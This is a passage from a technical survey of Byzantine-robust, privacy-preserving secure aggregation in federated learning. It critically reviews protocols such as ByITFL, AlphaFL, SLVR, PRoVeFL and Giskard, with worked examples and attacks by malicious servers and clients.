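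Division in a finite field needs more care than Xia and colleagues give it. If Σ₁ = 4 and Σ₂ = 3 modulo 101, the quotient is 26, because 4 × 26 = 104, which is 3 modulo 101. To get 0.75, the server has to search for a fraction with a small numerator and denominator that equals 26 modulo 101, and it finds 3/4. For this fraction to be unique, p must exceed twice the product of the largest possible numerator and denominator. The published condition covers only the numerator. With many coordinates, the exact fractions will also usually reveal Σ₁ and Σ₂, which λ was supposed to hide. The formula allows this only because ν is the exact quotient.

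Step 3 violates the formula because the server learns the squared length of each client's update, which is not among the terms after the bar. Xia and colleagues treat this length as constant, but rounding makes it vary. With q = 10, the update (0.6, 0.8) becomes (6, 8), whose squared length is always 100. The update (0.71, 0.71) has a squared length of 98, 113 or 128 after rounding, so the server can tell the two updates apart.

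When an update has many coordinates, its length indicates how many of them are non-zero. In the keyboard model, this could reveal roughly how many different words a client typed. With q = 1,024, as in the experiments, rounding adds about 16,700 to the squared length of a typical update with 100,000 non-zero coordinates, but only about 170 if there are 1,000. Both updates would pass the check, whose tolerance is 2 per cent of q², or about 21,000. A typical honest update with a million non-zero coordinates would fail it, because rounding would add about 167,000.

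### Why 38 clients

ByITFL tolerates b malicious clients, t colluding ones and e dropouts if

n ≥ 2b + (τ + 2)(m + t − 1) + e + 1,

where τ is the degree of h. Let b = 5, t = 5, e = 2, m = 1 and τ = 3. Each update is shared by a polynomial of degree m + t − 1 = 5. The trust score multiplies three such polynomials, and multiplying by the update and by λ adds two more, so λΣ₂ has degree 25. The server needs 26 correct values to decode it, plus two for each liar and one for each dropout, which makes 26 + 10 + 2 = 38 clients. The 2024 version used a polynomial of degree 6 and would need 53.

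This protection requires a lot of communication. Ignoring constant factors, each client sends dn³/m + n⁴ field elements per round, where d is the number of coordinates. For 38 clients and a million coordinates, the main term is 55 billion. The condition on p requires about 137 bits per element, so each client would send roughly a terabyte per round.

### What a trusted party saves

In LoByITFL, a trusted party gives each client i a random vector r_i before training and gives everyone a share of r_i. To share its update u_i, the client announces u_i − r_i, and the others add this difference to their shares of r_i. The trusted party also hands out Beaver triples, so multiplication no longer raises the degree of the sharing.

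An authentication tag replaces error correction. For a share s, the tag is αs + β, where only the server knows α and β. Modulo 101, with α = 7 and β = 20, the share 5 has the tag 55. To pass off 6 as the share, a client would have to raise the tag by α, and it can guess α with probability 1/p. The server must therefore not give α to malicious clients. Xia and colleagues assume that it does not, although the server may pool its view with the colluding clients.

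Since the server can discard false shares, n ≥ b + m + t + e is enough. For the values above, 13 clients suffice instead of 38. Communication per client falls to about (d/m + τ)n elements per round. With 38 clients and a million coordinates, this is 38 million elements, about 1,400 times fewer than in ByITFL.

These figures leave out the set-up. Each vector and triple can be used only once. For 40 clients, a million coordinates and m = 1, one round uses 202 million shares per client. With their tags, these take about 7 gigabytes, so each client would need 7 terabytes in advance for 1,000 rounds. Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Capacity of Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning*, note that researchers often ignore this overhead. The trusted party also remains a risk after set-up, because it knows every r_i and needs only one client's help to read all the updates.

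### Resilience as convergence

Xia and colleagues call a protocol resilient if training converges to the best model despite b malicious clients, whereas EIFFeL and PriRoAgg define integrity by the output of each round. Apart from the problem with division, ByITFL's decoding gives the server the output its rule prescribes, but Xia and colleagues' definition doesn't require this. Whether ByITFL meets their definition depends on a convergence theorem.

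The theorem assumes that the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards like a bowl in every direction, which is not true of neural networks. It also assumes that gradients change smoothly and have limited noise, and that every client's data and the root dataset come from the same distribution. After ρ rounds, the distance between the model and the optimum w* is then supposed to satisfy

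‖w⁽ρ⁾ − w*‖ ≤ (1 − Γ)^ρ ‖w⁽⁰⁾ − w*‖ + 12ηΔ₁/Γ,

where Γ = 1 − (√(1 − μ²/4L²) + 24ηΔ₂ + 2ηL). The learning rate is η, μ and L limit the curvature from below and above, and Δ₁ and Δ₂ measure errors that shrink as the root dataset grows.

This cannot hold for every learning rate. If η = 0, the model never changes, yet the bound shrinks to zero. The standard analysis of a gradient step produces the square root only for η = μ/2L². At that rate 2ηL equals μ/L, and Γ is always negative. Even in the best case, μ = L, the factor 1 − Γ is at least 1.87, so the bound nearly doubles every round and does not show convergence.

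The proof is flawed because it never uses the honest clients. It relies on a final step in which the server rescales the aggregate to the length of its own update and reverses it if it points the other way. Even with this step, if all clients were malicious, they could push the model at right angles to the gradient in every round, so it would never reach the optimum. A valid proof would have to limit how much weight the malicious clients can gain. Xia and colleagues themselves describe meaningful guarantees under weaker assumptions as an unsolved problem.

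### How well the polynomial works

The experiments used 40 clients, 10 of them malicious, and a root dataset of 100 examples. With these numbers, ByITFL can protect against at most three colluding clients, so the ten attackers could read honest clients' updates if they pooled their shares. LoByITFL could keep those updates private even if all ten colluded.

The table compares the polynomial with FLTrust when all clients' data come from the same distribution. Without an attack, accuracy was 88.6 per cent on Fashion-MNIST and 65.9 per cent on CIFAR-10. The ALIE attack ("a little is enough") shifts each coordinate by an amount small enough to look like normal variation.

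| Result, % | Fashion-MNIST, FLTrust | Fashion-MNIST, polynomial | CIFAR-10, FLTrust | CIFAR-10, polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, label flipping | 87.6 | 88.5 | 60.4 | 53.1 |
| Accuracy, Min-Max attack | 86.5 | 88.7 | 56.3 | 65.6 |
| Accuracy, ALIE | 66.4 | 32.7 | 20.9 | 27.1 |
| Backdoor success | 99.9 | 99.9 | 92.0 | 95.2 |

The polynomial is a reasonable substitute for FLTrust's function against most attacks, but neither stops backdoors, and ALIE badly damages both. Results were similar when clients held different mixes of classes.

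On CIFAR-10, an attack designed against Krum reduced the polynomial version's accuracy to 17.8 per cent. Xia and colleagues raised this to 62.7 per cent by leaving out the final rescaling and reversal, but their convergence proof depends on that step.

### Clients with different data

Rules such as Krum may reject an honest client because its data are unusual. *Nearest-neighbour mixing* reduces this problem by replacing each update with the sum of the n − b updates closest to it, including itself, before applying the rule. *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Egger and Bitar, 2025) does this on secret shares, without a root dataset.

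The server decodes the distances between updates and chooses each client's neighbours. It retrieves each sum by *private information retrieval*, a way to query stored data without revealing which items are queried, so the clients do not learn who the neighbours are. The clients add a shared random vector to each sum to hide it from the server. The server secret-shares these masked sums among the clients, who remove the masks and apply Krum or multi-Krum to the result.

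The protocol needs n > max{3b, 2(z + b)}, where z is the number of colluding clients. For b = z = 5, it needs at least 21 clients. Its privacy guarantee is weaker than ByITFL's because it allows the server to learn all distances between updates and between the mixed sums, and it assumes that the server does not collude with clients. Every client knows the masks, so one colluding client would let the server read every mixed sum.

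Egger and Bitar tested the method on handwritten digits with 40 clients, 10 of them malicious, and very uneven data. With multi-Krum, mixing raised the best accuracy from 52.8 to 61.1 per cent when attackers reversed the signs of their updates, and from 87.1 to 89.3 per cent when they mislabelled their data. With Krum, mixing raised the best accuracy under the mislabelling attack from 62.1 to 89.7 per cent.

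Communication per client grows with dn². According to *Foundations of Future Communication Systems* (2026), Bitar proposes to offset this with zeroth-order optimisation. All clients nudge the model in the same random directions and report only how much their loss changes. For the language model RoBERTa-large, this replaced 355 million coordinates with five numbers per training step.

### Voting through edge servers

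*TIERSECAGG* (Joo, Hong and Shin, 2026) combines information-theoretic privacy with tolerance of dropouts and false shares in a two-level system. Devices send the signs of their updates to a nearby edge server, which learns only the majority sign for each coordinate. The edge servers send these majorities to a central cloud, which computes their weighted sum.

Suppose three devices vote +1, +1 and −1, so the total is x = 1. The polynomial 2x³ − x, taken modulo 5, gives the majority for every possible total. The devices hold shares of a random mask a and of its powers, prepared in advance. They reveal x − a, which is uniformly random, and use it to compute shares of 2x³ − x without further multiplications between them.

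Privacy at this level holds against an edge server and fewer than half of its devices, as long as all of them follow the protocol. With six devices and protection against one colluder, the edge server can correct false messages and dropouts if twice the number of false messages plus the number of dropouts is at most 3. In tests on motion-sensor data, accuracy stayed at 92.3 per cent up to this limit and fell to 40.1 per cent when the total reached 6.

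The protocol does not check that a device's vote is +1 or −1. If two honest devices vote −1 and a malicious one shares the value 3, the total is 1 and the protocol reports a majority of +1.

Masks that cancel in the sum hide each report the edge servers send to the cloud. The protocol requires that fewer than a quarter of the edge servers be malicious and that none collude with the cloud. The cloud can detect inconsistent shares, but not a false majority that an edge server shares correctly. Joo and colleagues only bound the effect of such false reports. Each malicious edge server can change the weighted total by at most twice its weight, which reverses the outcome only when the vote is close.

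## Aggregation by several servers or by committees

With a single server, the clients do most of the secret computation themselves. They exchange shares, check one another's messages and stay online for several rounds. A second server that does not collude with the first can take over this work, so each client only has to send one share of its update to each server.

### Two servers that follow the protocol

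In *Secure Byzantine-Robust Machine Learning*, by He and colleagues, each client splits its update into two random-looking vectors that add up to it. One goes to a "model server", which will hold the aggregate, and the other to a "worker server", which applies the robust rule. Suppose two clients hold 3 and 6 and calculate modulo 101. The first splits 3 into 40 and 64, and the second splits 6 into 75 and 32. The model server subtracts its shares and gets −35, and the worker server does the same and gets 32, so together they hold shares of the difference, −3. The servers square this difference using a Beaver triple prepared in advance, and only the worker server learns the result, 9.

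The worker server feeds all the distances into a rule such as multi-Krum, which gives each client a weight. The worker server then secret-shares the weights with the model server, and the two servers compute the weighted sum z, which the model server publishes.

Any two shares add up to some value, so a malicious client cannot send inconsistent shares. The protocol therefore needs no commitments or error correction, and only the robust rule limits how many malicious clients it can tolerate. A client uploads at most twice as much data as it would without protection, and there are no masks to repair if it drops out. As He and colleagues prove, the output is identical to the rule's output on unprotected updates, provided that both servers follow the protocol.

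He and colleagues consider an update private from the model server if the probability that client i holds it, given everything the server observes, equals the probability given the aggregate z alone. For the worker server, the condition is the same, with the pairwise distances between updates in place of z. Splitting this information between two servers improves on BREA, where one server holds both the distances and the sum. But the model server publishes z to all clients, and any one of them can pass it to the worker server. He and colleagues allow servers to collude with malicious clients, yet their argument for the worker server assumes that it does not know z.

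### One simulator for each server

Qin, Yang and Tang (2025), in *Efficient Byzantine-Robust Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Dimension Compression*, also use two semi-honest servers. One adds up the updates. The other holds a small clean dataset and computes weights as in FLTrust, which requires the length of each update and its cosine with a reference update. This second server learns both numbers for every client and sends the weights to the first.

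A proof by simulation has to treat the servers separately. The simulator for the second server receives each client's length and cosine. One share of an update is uniformly random, so the simulator can replace it with a random vector and choose decrypted results that match the length and cosine. The simulator for the first server receives the weights and the aggregate, and substitutes encryptions of zero for any ciphertexts that this server cannot decrypt. The two shares add up to the update, so no simulator with only this information could reproduce both servers' views together.

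Computing on encrypted vectors is slow, so the protocol first compresses each update with a random matrix. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, k coordinates preserve a squared distance to within a factor of 1 ± ε, with probability 1 − δ, if

k ≥ (4 + 2 ln(1/δ))/ε².

For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, 1,322 coordinates are enough, however long the original vectors are. Qin and colleagues compress vectors up to 10,000-fold. At that ratio, a vector of a million coordinates would be reduced to 100, which would allow errors of 36 per cent for the same δ, but they report that the defence still works. In their tests, compression made the computation 25 to 35 times faster.

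The lemma applies only to updates chosen without knowledge of the matrix. If the matrix added two coordinates, the update (50, −49) would compress to the same value as (1, 0). The protocol sums the uncompressed updates, so (50, −49) would distort the sum by its full size. The matrix must therefore stay hidden from malicious clients.

### AlphaFL: catching a dishonest server

A malicious server could falsify the sum by changing its shares. ELSA, a two-server protocol (Rathee and colleagues, 2023), limits the length of each update and lets clients prepare the random values the servers need. Jiang, Zarezadeh and colleagues write in *AlphaFL* (2025) that ELSA concentrates on privacy and does not ensure that the output is correct.

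AlphaFL adds an authentication tag αx to every shared value x. The key α is the sum of two parts, one for each server. As with LoByITFL's tags, a server that changes its share of x cannot adjust the tag to match without knowing α. AlphaFL calculates modulo a power of 2, where such tags need extra bits. Modulo 16, for example, adding 8 to a value changes its tag by 8α, which is 0 whenever α is even, so such a change would go unnoticed half the time. AlphaFL therefore stores k-bit values and their tags modulo 2^(k+s), which lowers the chance of an undetected change to about 2^(−s). The experiments used k = 64 and s = 63.

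The tags must also bind the servers to the shares that the client sent. If the servers made the tags themselves, a malicious one could first replace its share. AlphaFL's *input commitment* prevents this in one of two ways:

- **No collusion between servers and clients.** The client learns both halves of the key, computes the tags and secret-shares them. The servers check a random combination of all the values against the same combination of their tags. A client that sends a false tag passes with probability at most 2^(−63).
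- **A server may collude with clients.** A client that knew α could now give it to the dishonest server. The parties instead compute the tag as α₁x₀ + α₁x₁ + α₀x, where x₀ and x₁ are the shares of x. The servers prepare the first term in advance, since x₀ is random, and the second server computes the second term alone. For the third, the client and the first server use *vector oblivious linear evaluation*, which gives them shares of a product without revealing either factor to the other party.

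Jiang and colleagues also found that the input protocol in MP-SPDZ, a software library for secure computation, is unsafe when a client colludes with a server, because the two could recover the other server's half of the key.

### A bound that nobody sees

In ELSA, clients share each coordinate of their updates as 32 separate bits, so no coordinate can exceed a fixed size. The servers then compute each update's squared length and compare it with a bound calculated from the current updates. ELSA reveals the result of each comparison. Attackers who know the lengths of their own updates could use these results to narrow down the bound, which depends on honest clients' data.

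AlphaFL keeps the bound secret, as well as which updates pass the check. If x is a value in a client's update and y is 1 when the update is accepted and 0 when it is rejected, the servers need shares of xy. They prepare shares of a random number a, a random bit b and their product c = ab, then reveal e = x − a and whether y and b differ. If y = b, then xy = c + eb; otherwise xy = e + a − c − eb. For example, if x = 7, y = 1, a = 3 and b = 0, then e = 4, c = 0 and xy = 4 + 3 = 7. This "silent select" halves the communication of the usual method. The servers still reveal how many updates passed, because they divide the sum by this number.

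With the parameters in the experiments, the limit on coordinates is too loose to prevent wrap-around, which is its purpose. If four coordinates are −2³¹ and the rest are zero, their squares add up to 4 × 2⁶² = 2⁶⁴, which is 0 modulo 2⁶⁴. The update then appears to have length zero and passes the length check. To prevent this with 100,000 coordinates, each would have to fit into 24 bits.

Attackers can also easily manipulate the bound, because it is meant to be the mean of all the update lengths. If three honest updates have length 1 and two attackers send updates of lengths 10 and 100, the mean is 22.6, so the servers reject the update of length 100 but accept the one of length 10. A bound based on the median would be much harder to manipulate. Jiang and colleagues leave the choice of bound to other research.

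### What AlphaFL proves and what it costs

The proofs use *universal composability*, a stricter form of simulation. An outside program chooses the inputs, receives the outputs and communicates with the adversary throughout. This program must not be able to distinguish the real protocol from an ideal functionality combined with a simulator. Protocols that meet this definition stay secure when combined, so a designer can prove each part secure separately.

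For input commitment, the functionality draws the key α, takes the client's update and lets the adversary choose the corrupted server's shares. It then gives the honest server matching shares and tags. When a server and clients collude, the adversary may also guess a set of values that contains the honest server's half of the key. The functionality confirms a correct guess and aborts on a wrong one. This guess models cheating that succeeds only for certain keys. The functionality has to draw the key itself because values and tags do not always determine it. For example, modulo 8, the value 2 with the tag 4 is consistent with both α = 2 and α = 6.

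Three theorems cover the two versions of input commitment and the preparation of random squares for the norm check. None covers the whole aggregation, which also includes the comparison and the silent select. The guarantee is security with abort, so a corrupted party can still stop the protocol.

Jiang and colleagues measured the time for one aggregation on a simulated fast network:

| Clients | Parameters | ELSA, seconds | AlphaFL without collusion, seconds | AlphaFL with collusion, seconds |
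|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100,000 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 28.7 |
| 40 | 100,000 | 4.0 | 7.2 | 111.1 |
| 10 | 300,000 | 4.5 | 5.6 | 84.8 |
| 40 | 300,000 | 12.2 | 21.4 | 338.2 |

The headline figure of 25 to 79 per cent more running time than ELSA applies only to the version that does not tolerate collusion, and it excludes the time for preparing random values. The version that tolerates collusion took 19 to 28 times as long as ELSA. In the largest test, it sent 387 gigabytes in total. That is almost 10 gigabytes per client, for an update that would take 1.2 megabytes without protection.

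### SLVR: testing updates on other clients' data

A norm check cannot tell whether an update makes the model worse. Choi, Rachuri and colleagues (2025), in *SLVR*, test this directly by running each client's model on other clients' data. Clients secret-share their updates, along with a random sample of their training examples, among a committee of computing nodes. Fewer than half of these nodes may be corrupt. With m clients, of whom b are malicious, the nodes proceed as follows:

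1. **Draw panels.** For each client, they pick 2b + 1 clients at random, whose data will test its model.
2. **Check lengths.** They reject updates longer than a fixed multiple of the median length.
3. **Score.** They compute how much more accurate the client's model is than the previous global model on each panel member's data. They drop the b/2 highest and b/2 lowest results and average the rest.
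4. **Select.** They keep the m − b clients with the highest scores, multiply every update by a hidden 0 or 1, and reveal only the sum.

With 100 clients and b = 10, each panel has 21 members, so the nodes evaluate 2,100 combinations of a client's model and a panel member's data, working only on secret shares. Nobody learns which clients failed, which avoids the leak in EIFFeL. But the nodes always discard the ten lowest-scoring updates, even if every client is honest, and these are most likely to come from clients with unusual data.

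Choi and colleagues allow for malicious clients and consider both corrupted nodes that follow the protocol and corrupted nodes that may deviate from it. The framework can use existing protocols for either case. If the chosen protocol is secure with abort, the sum is correct whenever the protocol finishes. The theorem assumes ideal functionalities for evaluating a model, sorting and drawing random values. Everything else is local computation or calls to such subprotocols, so the proof is short. The proof does not cover what the sum itself reveals.

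The committee also holds more sensitive data than AlphaFL's servers do. In a three-node committee, any two nodes that colluded could read the clients' training examples as well as their updates.

The trimming in step 3 does not remove every false score. A random panel of 21 contains about two malicious clients on average, but about one panel in 200 contains six or more. If six give an accomplice the maximum score of 1, one of these scores remains after trimming, along with ten honest ones. The accomplice's update could then lower accuracy by almost 10 percentage points and still score above zero. Trimming b results from each end would leave the median and remove this advantage.

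### Results under adaptive attack

Choi and colleagues trained image classifiers with 100 clients, 10 of them malicious, and designed an attack around each defence's rules. Against SLVR, they let malicious panel members set their scores directly, giving 1 to accomplices and −1 to honest clients, and proved that no other manipulation of the test data is more effective. But they used a known heuristic to search for the harmful updates, so a stronger attack may exist.

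The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 500 rounds under these adaptive attacks:

| Check | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| Norm bound from the previous round's updates | 21.8 |
| Norm bound from public data | 12.2 |
| Distance from a public reference update | 29.1 |
| Cosine similarity | 22.1 |
| SLVR | 73.3 |

The reported gain of "up to 50%" therefore means roughly 50 percentage points, compared with simple checks of the kind RoFL, ELSA and EIFFeL can perform. Against the best of these checks, the lead was 44 points. On handwritten digits it was only about 1 point, and under attacks that were not tailored to the defence, SLVR did no better than the others. The comparison included no backdoor attacks. An update that makes the model misclassify only rare inputs would barely change the accuracy on a panel's data, so SLVR's score would probably not reveal it.

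### PRoVeFL: one honest server among several

SLVR needs a majority of honest nodes, while *PRoVeFL* is meant to need only one honest server among two or more. The servers create a joint encryption key, and decryption requires all of them. They then create an encrypted random number r that none of them knows. Each client multiplies its encrypted update by r and sends each server a different slice of the coordinates. The servers compute differences or distances on the encrypted slices, then jointly decrypt the masked results and compare them. Multiplying by r does not change which of two distances is smaller, so the servers can apply Krum or a trimmed mean without comparing encrypted values, which is slow.

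Clients publish a commitment g^u for each coordinate u so that a server that computes falsely can be detected. Other servers check every decrypted result against these commitments, and an honest server stops the protocol if a check fails. One theorem states that a single corrupted server can get a false result accepted only with negligible probability. Two others state that such a server learns nothing from the encrypted inputs or from the masked results. These theorems cover only one corrupted server, whereas the threat model allows all servers but one to collude with each other and with clients.

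The privacy claims do not hold even for one server. The commitments contain no randomness, so anyone can test guesses against them, as in BREA and EIFFeL. The masked results also leak the ratios between the differences, because every difference is multiplied by the same r. If r = 17, the differences 2 and 6 become 34 and 102, and their ratio is still 3. The proof treats the masked results as independent random numbers, but if they were, the servers could not use them to find the smallest distance.

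Collusion makes this worse, because two clients who know the difference between their own updates can divide the masked value by it to obtain r. The proposed remedy adds a small random number to each result. To preserve the order, this number must be less than half the product of r and the smallest difference that matters. If r is 1,000,000 and that smallest difference is 0.01, the added number must be below 5,000. A known difference of 0.5 then produces a value between 500,000 and 505,000, which reveals r to within 1 per cent. The colluders can then estimate all the other differences almost as well. The checks against the commitments would also have to allow for the added numbers.

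The experiments compared PRoVeFL with ELSA and Prio only on rules that limit each coordinate, and PRoVeFL was faster. With two servers, 200 clients and 500,000 parameters, a client needed 0.7 seconds with PRoVeFL, 38 with ELSA and 78 with Prio. The servers took 3.5, 31 and 458 seconds respectively. Krum is much more demanding, requiring 26 gigabytes of communication with 200 clients and 100,000 parameters.

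The paper describes the verification effort as independent of the number of clients, but Krum compares 19,900 pairs of updates in this example. Each of the two servers would have to check 50,000 coordinates for every pair, or almost a billion results. At a tenth of a millisecond per result, this would take more than a day.

### Giskard: committees instead of a server

*Giskard*, by Touat and colleagues, has no central server. It arranges the parties in a tree of small committees, drawn at random during set-up. The parties find the median of each coordinate by counting, because sorting a million secret values would be far too slow. In each step, every party learns a public number p and secret-shares a 1 if its own value is at most p, and a 0 otherwise. The committees add up these bits on the way to the root of the tree. If more than half of the values are at most p, the search continues below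 p, and otherwise above it.

In an example with honest values 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0, one malicious party, and a range from −4 to 4, the search starts at 0. No honest value is below 0, so the count of 1s is at most 1 and the search moves up. At 2, all four honest parties share a 1, so the search moves down. Each step halves the range, and the search closes in on 1.0. The malicious party can contradict itself from step to step, but it can change each count by only 1. The committees enforce this limit by checking that b(1 − b) = 0 for every shared b and replacing any b that fails the check with 0.

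A theorem in the universal composability framework covers n parties of which fewer than n/4 are malicious, provided the set-up has produced committees that are each less than a quarter malicious. Error correction then lets the honest parties finish without aborting. For a single coordinate, before any noise is added, the result differs from the honest mean by at most √κ₀ standard deviations plus half the search precision, where κ₀ = (n − f)/(⌈n/2⌉ − f) for f malicious parties. When a quarter of the parties are malicious, √κ₀ is about 1.7.

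The adversary has to choose which parties to corrupt before the committees are drawn. With a million parties, 10 per cent of them malicious, a committee needs roughly 360 members to be safe. An adversary who could wait until the committees were known would need to corrupt only about 90 members of the root committee.

The root committee adds random noise to each count before revealing it. This provides *differential privacy*, a limit on how much any one party's data can affect the probability of any result. The noise has to protect every count revealed during training, which comes to 100 million counts for 100 rounds, 100,000 coordinates and 10 search steps. At a privacy budget of ρ = 1, the noise in each count would have a standard deviation of about 7,100. This much noise is tolerable with a million parties but would overwhelm the counts with only a thousand.

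Touat and colleagues calculated the communication from a cost model. With 10 per cent malicious parties, the busiest party would transfer 392 gigabytes in a group of 1,000 and 1.99 terabytes in a group of a million. The amount grows far more slowly with group size than it would if one committee did all the work. However, these figures are for the median of a single coordinate, so for a model with 1,000 parameters, the busiest party in the larger group would transfer about 2 petabytes per round.

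The training experiments were much smaller and ran without the cryptography. With 100 parties, 25 of them malicious, and evenly distributed data, Giskard's median reached an accuracy of 97 to 98 per cent on handwritten digits and 48 to 57 per cent on CIFAR-10. With uneven data, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to between 11 and 31 per cent. In a test with 11,850 parties, adding noise to the counts worked better than adding it to each update in 11 of 12 settings.

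### Who would run the other servers

Roy Chowdhury and colleagues designed EIFFeL for a single server because they consider a second, independent server unrealistic for a company's deployment. If the company chooses and pays the second server's operator, the operator may find it hard to refuse a request for its secret shares. This objection is weaker for a group of hospitals or banks, where several members could each run a server and none controls the others.

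Collusion is also harder to detect than a false result. An altered share in AlphaFL fails a check, but two servers that privately exchange their shares can read every update without leaving a trace in the protocol. If they have kept old shares, they can also read updates from earlier rounds. He et al. suggest that a large penalty could deter servers from colluding with clients, but this works only if someone can discover the collusion.

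The benefit of extra servers depends on how many of them must cooperate to read an update. A higher threshold protects against more collusion but tolerates fewer failures, as with VeriFL's clients.

This trust makes training much faster for clients. In Jiang and colleagues' tests with four clients and 273,000 parameters, RoFL's single-server protocol took almost four hours, mostly to create proofs, while AlphaFL took 3 seconds without collusion and 33 seconds with it. The gap depends on the set-up, since Lycklama and colleagues measured only 154 seconds for a client's proof at a similar model size. However, RoFL sent less data, 0.3 gigabytes in total compared with 0.9 and 36 for the two versions of AlphaFL. This difference matters more for phones than for hospitals with fast connections.

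## A server that departs from the protocol, and what the permitted output reveals

With one server or several, clients compute their updates from a model they are sent. The privacy proofs for sums take each client's update as given and show that the protocol hides it. But a malicious server can influence the update through the model it sends.

### Different models for different clients

*Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) describes an attack in which the server sends the real model to one target client and an altered model to everyone else. The altered model produces an update of zero on any data, because a ReLU neuron has zero gradient if its weighted sum is never positive. The sum that secure aggregation gives the server is therefore the target's update.

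In the example with three clients whose inputs are 5, 9 and 20, the server can read client 2's update by sending altered models to clients 1 and 3. These models make both clients submit 0 when they follow the protocol, so the sum is 0 + 9 + 0 = 9. The attack takes one round, needs no colluding clients and works as well with a million clients as with three.

The simulation guarantee still holds, because the simulator receives the honest clients' sum, which is now 9. It could choose 50, 59 and 0, which also add up to 9 modulo 100, and mask them as usual. No efficient algorithm could distinguish the result from the real view. As Pasquini and colleagues point out, the attack would work even if a trusted party added up the updates.

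The weakness is in the function that the definition specifies. Under a definition for the whole training round, the server would give the trusted party one model, each client would give it a dataset, and the trusted party would return the sum of the resulting updates. In the example, this sum is 34 for the real model and 0 for the altered one. A simulator that received either number could not produce a view containing 9, so a protocol that lets the server send both models would fail this definition.

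Clients can easily notice an all-zero update, but a second version of the attack is harder to detect. The server trains the target's model so that two parameters have a non-zero gradient only if the target's batch contains a particular image. It disables the same two parameters in the other clients' models, so the values for those parameters in the summed update show whether the target has that image. In tests on three image datasets, the signal always appeared when the image was present. The server's inference was right about 99 per cent of the time for batches of up to 128 images, and at least 96 per cent in the worst configuration.

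### Security against a malicious server

Because of this attack, Hou and colleagues consider EIFFeL and RoFL secure only against a semi-honest server. They are right that a malicious server can obtain a client's update despite either protocol's proof. An update of zero meets any norm bound, so a validity test does not help. If a stricter test rejected the zeros, the sum would still contain only the target's update.

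But proofs against a malicious server rule out other attacks, such as the one in which the server gives clients conflicting lists of dropouts. That attack works even if every client has the same model. The second theorem of Bonawitz and colleagues rules it out, whereas a proof for semi-honest servers doesn't cover it. A protocol proven secure against a malicious server would resist both attacks if clients also made sure that they all had the same model. PriRoAgg would still rely on the server to exclude only clients that had cheated.

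Verifiable aggregation could prevent the attack if clients computed each new model themselves from the verified sum. In Guo's protocol, however, clients may verify sums only after several rounds. The attack needs only one round, so the server could send each client a different false sum and complete the attack before any client verifies the sums.

### Binding the masks to the model

As a remedy, Pasquini and colleagues suggest that each pair of clients derive its mask from both their shared secret and the model each received. The clients compute the mask with a pseudorandom function, which turns a secret and an input into a random-looking value. Their masks match and cancel as before if they received the same model, but not if their models differ.

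| Client | Model received | Update | Masks | Value sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Altered | 0 | + 88 + 70 | 58 |
| 2 | Real | 9 | − 40 + 15 | 84 |
| 3 | Altered | 0 | − 70 − 61 | 69 |

Clients 1 and 3 both use 70, which cancels. The other pairs' values do not cancel, because client 1 adds 88 where client 2 subtracts 40, and client 2 adds 15 where client 3 subtracts 61. The server obtains 58 + 84 + 69, which is 11 modulo 100. This total is client 2's update, 9, plus a random number the server does not know, so the server learns nothing about the update from it. A simulator could reproduce this view without even knowing the honest clients' sum.

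The remedy needs no extra messages, but it works only for protocols with masks that cancel. BREA, EIFFeL and PriRoAgg hide updates by secret sharing, so their clients would have to compare models directly. Pasquini and colleagues propose this as a second remedy, in which each client signs the model it received, or a hash of it, and stops if another client's differs. This can take an additional round. EIFFeL's clients could post the hashes on its bulletin board, and PriRoAgg's clients could send them with their encrypted shares. For both remedies, clients need a reliable way to obtain one another's public keys, since the server could otherwise impersonate them.

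*On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, a survey from August 2025, recommends such consistency checks. *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (Suimon, Koizumi and colleagues, August 2025) points out that the checks do not detect an altered model that the server sends to every client, and that they do not suit systems in which clients are meant to have different models. Some attacks send all clients the same altered model, which makes most clients' values zero in certain coordinates, so that the sum there equals one client's value.

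Suimon and colleagues therefore reveal a coordinate of the sum only if at least t clients have a non-zero value there. Clients add an extra mask to each non-zero coordinate, and a small group of helpers releases these masks only where at least t clients contributed. The server and the helpers have to know which of each client's coordinates are non-zero. Suimon and colleagues consider this a minor threat, but in the keyboard model it would show which words a client typed. The rule also counts non-zero values of any size. If a malicious server makes the other clients' values tiny instead of zero, the coordinate passes the test and the sum is still almost exactly the target's value.

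### Testing a guess against one sum

A server can also learn about individual clients without deviating from the protocol. Suppose it has two candidates for a client's update and is trying to determine which one the client sent. If each update were a single number and the other clients' total typically varied by 100, the sum would hardly show whether the client sent 5 or 6. But a model update has many coordinates, and the server can combine the little evidence that each one provides.

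Ngo, Östman and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Aggregation is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks*, treat the other clients' total as normally distributed noise. Let Δ be the distance between the two candidates, measured in standard deviations of this noise. If both kinds of error are equally likely, the best test is wrong with probability Φ(−Δ/2), where Φ is the distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For updates of bounded length, with d coordinates and n other clients, the two most different candidates satisfy

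Δ ≥ 2√(d/n).

For d = 210 and n = 89, Δ is at least 3.07, so the server would be wrong at most 6 per cent of the time. Reducing Δ to 1 would raise the error rate to 31 per cent, but the group would need at least four other clients for every model parameter.

Ngo and colleagues tested the attack on the first training round, with 60 to 90 of 100 clients taking part. The server simulated training to learn how updates usually vary. With a 210-parameter model, both error rates could be as low as 0.5 per cent, and they were lower still with a 7,850-parameter model for handwritten digits. Increasing the number of participants from 60 to 90 made little difference. The researchers searched thousands of simulated updates for the two that were easiest to tell apart, so the experiment shows how badly privacy can fail, but not how often a server could identify an ordinary update. The server also needs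 to have the candidate updates in advance.

In *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?*, Elkordy, Zhang and colleagues (2022) reached a more reassuring conclusion. They estimated the mutual information between one client's update and the sum of all the updates, and found that it falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of clients. With more than 20 clients and batches of 32 CIFAR-10 images, the mutual information was below 5 per cent of the information in a batch.

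The two results are compatible. Elkordy and colleagues estimate that one photograph contains 1,403 bits of information, so 5 per cent of the information in a batch is about 2,200 bits. Deciding between two candidates takes only one bit, so a small percentage can be enough to answer a specific question about a client.

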